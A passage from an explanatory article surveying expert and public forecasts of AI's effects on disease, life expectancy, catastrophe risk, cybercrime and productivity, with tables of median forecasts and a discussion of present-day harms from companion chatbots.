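The rapid scenario looks far more dramatic in LEAP's forecasts about health and safety than in economists' forecasts of growth. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's possible effects on disease and lifespan in the tenth wave, and about catastrophes and crime in the ninth. These are the median expert's answers.

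| Outcome | Recent figure | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | None so far | 2% | 10% |
| US cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $21 billion (2025) | $46 billion | $70 billion |

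The same panel expects rapid progress to add ten years to life expectancy and to bring a 10% chance of a disaster that would kill at least one person in ten. Both forecasts could be reasonable, since the life-expectancy figure is a median and describes a world in which the disaster probably doesn't happen. If progress is rapid, the typical expert expects AI to account for about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century.

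The cybercrime forecasts can be checked soonest. Reported losses doubled between 2022 and 2025. If they kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $84 billion in 2031, more than the median forecast even for rapid progress. The experts therefore expected losses to grow more slowly in both scenarios, although many also wrote that AI would make fraud easier. The FBI's total covers all cyber-enabled crime that victims report, so a further rise wouldn't by itself show that AI was responsible.

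Experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a single event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. They thought such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035, which makes the overall chance by that date about 31%. They most often expected the cause to be a mistake by AI in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack. They also gave a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly.

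In another ninth-wave question, experts gave an even chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This came close to meeting the question's terms, but it didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

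Many benefits won't appear in GDP. The median expert thought the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. People get much of this value free or for a small subscription, so it adds little to measured output. But these figures are guesses about what a survey would find, and a few heavy users pull the average up. Forecasters also expected life satisfaction to stay close to 5.5 out of 10, however fast AI advanced.

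### Where experts and the public differ

The public expects AI to spread more slowly than experts do, but is less optimistic about its effects. It predicted that AI would assist 10% of work hours in 2030, while experts predicted 18%. The public also put the chance of a major harm event by 2050 at 35%, compared with the experts' 62%. Yet in the eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, only 42% of the public expected AI's effect on the US over twenty years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

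| People will get | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Better at solving problems | 72.7% | 48.6% |
| Better at making difficult decisions | 58.3% | 36.9% |
| Worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 66.7% |

The two groups agree about relationships, though they disagree about much else. Only about half of superforecasters shared the worry. Nobody has a test that could settle who is right, because "worse at forming relationships" could mean fewer friends, shorter marriages or just more time with a chatbot.

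In the study by Karger and colleagues, the public was also more likely than economists to support a government job guarantee (57.1% compared with 13.7%). Economists preferred retraining people whose jobs AI threatens (71.8% supported it), but gave it only a 10% chance of becoming policy. They thought retraining would bring roughly 2.8 million people back into the labour force by 2030 if AI progress is rapid.

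### Harm from systems that already exist

LEAP's question about a major harm event covers only events that kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. It would miss most of the present harms that critics of the European Commission listed, such as discrimination, psychological damage and invasions of privacy. A hiring system, for example, could treat a million applicants unfairly without reaching either threshold.

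Two of these harms can come from the same product, as in the case of Character.AI, a companion service that had 20 million monthly users in 2025. Families sued the company over the deaths of minors who used the service, and Futurism reported in October 2026 that the company had announced its bankruptcy. A lawsuit doesn't establish that a chatbot caused a death, and suicide usually has several causes. But the families describe the danger as emotional attachment, which a fairly simple chatbot can produce.

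The bankruptcy created a privacy problem. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats, which may include things people have told nobody else. In December the company announced a buyer for its platform and said user data would be transferred with it, except data belonging to people under 18. The court still has to approve the sale.

### Large effects without superintelligence

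Every change measured so far comes from AI that falls short of superintelligence. People already use it for a noticeable share of their working time. It has transformed programming and may have made it harder for young people to find office jobs. Murphy and colleagues note that the economist Jason Furman estimated the AI boom accounted for roughly half of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. That growth came mainly from spending on computers and software, which raises GDP whether or not the products are useful.

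Their effect on productivity is probably still small. A rough estimate is

gain in output per hour = share of hours AI assists × gain in each assisted hour

If AI makes an assisted hour 20% more productive, using it for 5.7% of work hours, the share Todd reports, would raise output per hour by about 1.1%. Using it for 18% of hours, as LEAP forecasts, would raise output per hour by 3.6%. Moving from the first share to the second over five years would add half a percentage point a year to growth, which equals the gap between economists' forecast of 2.5% and the 2% typical of official forecasts. AI no better than today's could therefore produce the growth economists expect by 2030, if enough people used it.

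The same arithmetic allows for larger effects. If AI assisted half of all working hours and made each of them 50% more productive, output per hour would rise by 25%. Spread over fifteen years, that is 1.5% a year, faster than total factor productivity has grown recently. This would require much better AI than we have now and great changes in how companies work, but not superintelligence. The 20% and 50% are assumptions, though, and the evidence on software releases suggests that not all of the gain in speed becomes extra output.

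As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, the effects of a new technology can lag far behind its invention. One example is rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. Insilico Medicine found it with AI and gave it to the first patient in a final-stage trial in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three or four years if all goes well.

Jobs can also outlast the need for them. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* quotes the forecaster Patrick Molgaard, who gives the example of photo-processing workers. Their number took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though digital cameras had already made the work almost obsolete. A company could build superintelligence in 2028 and barely affect the employment figures for 2029. Much weaker AI could also cause a sharp rise in unemployment once employers finally learned to use it.
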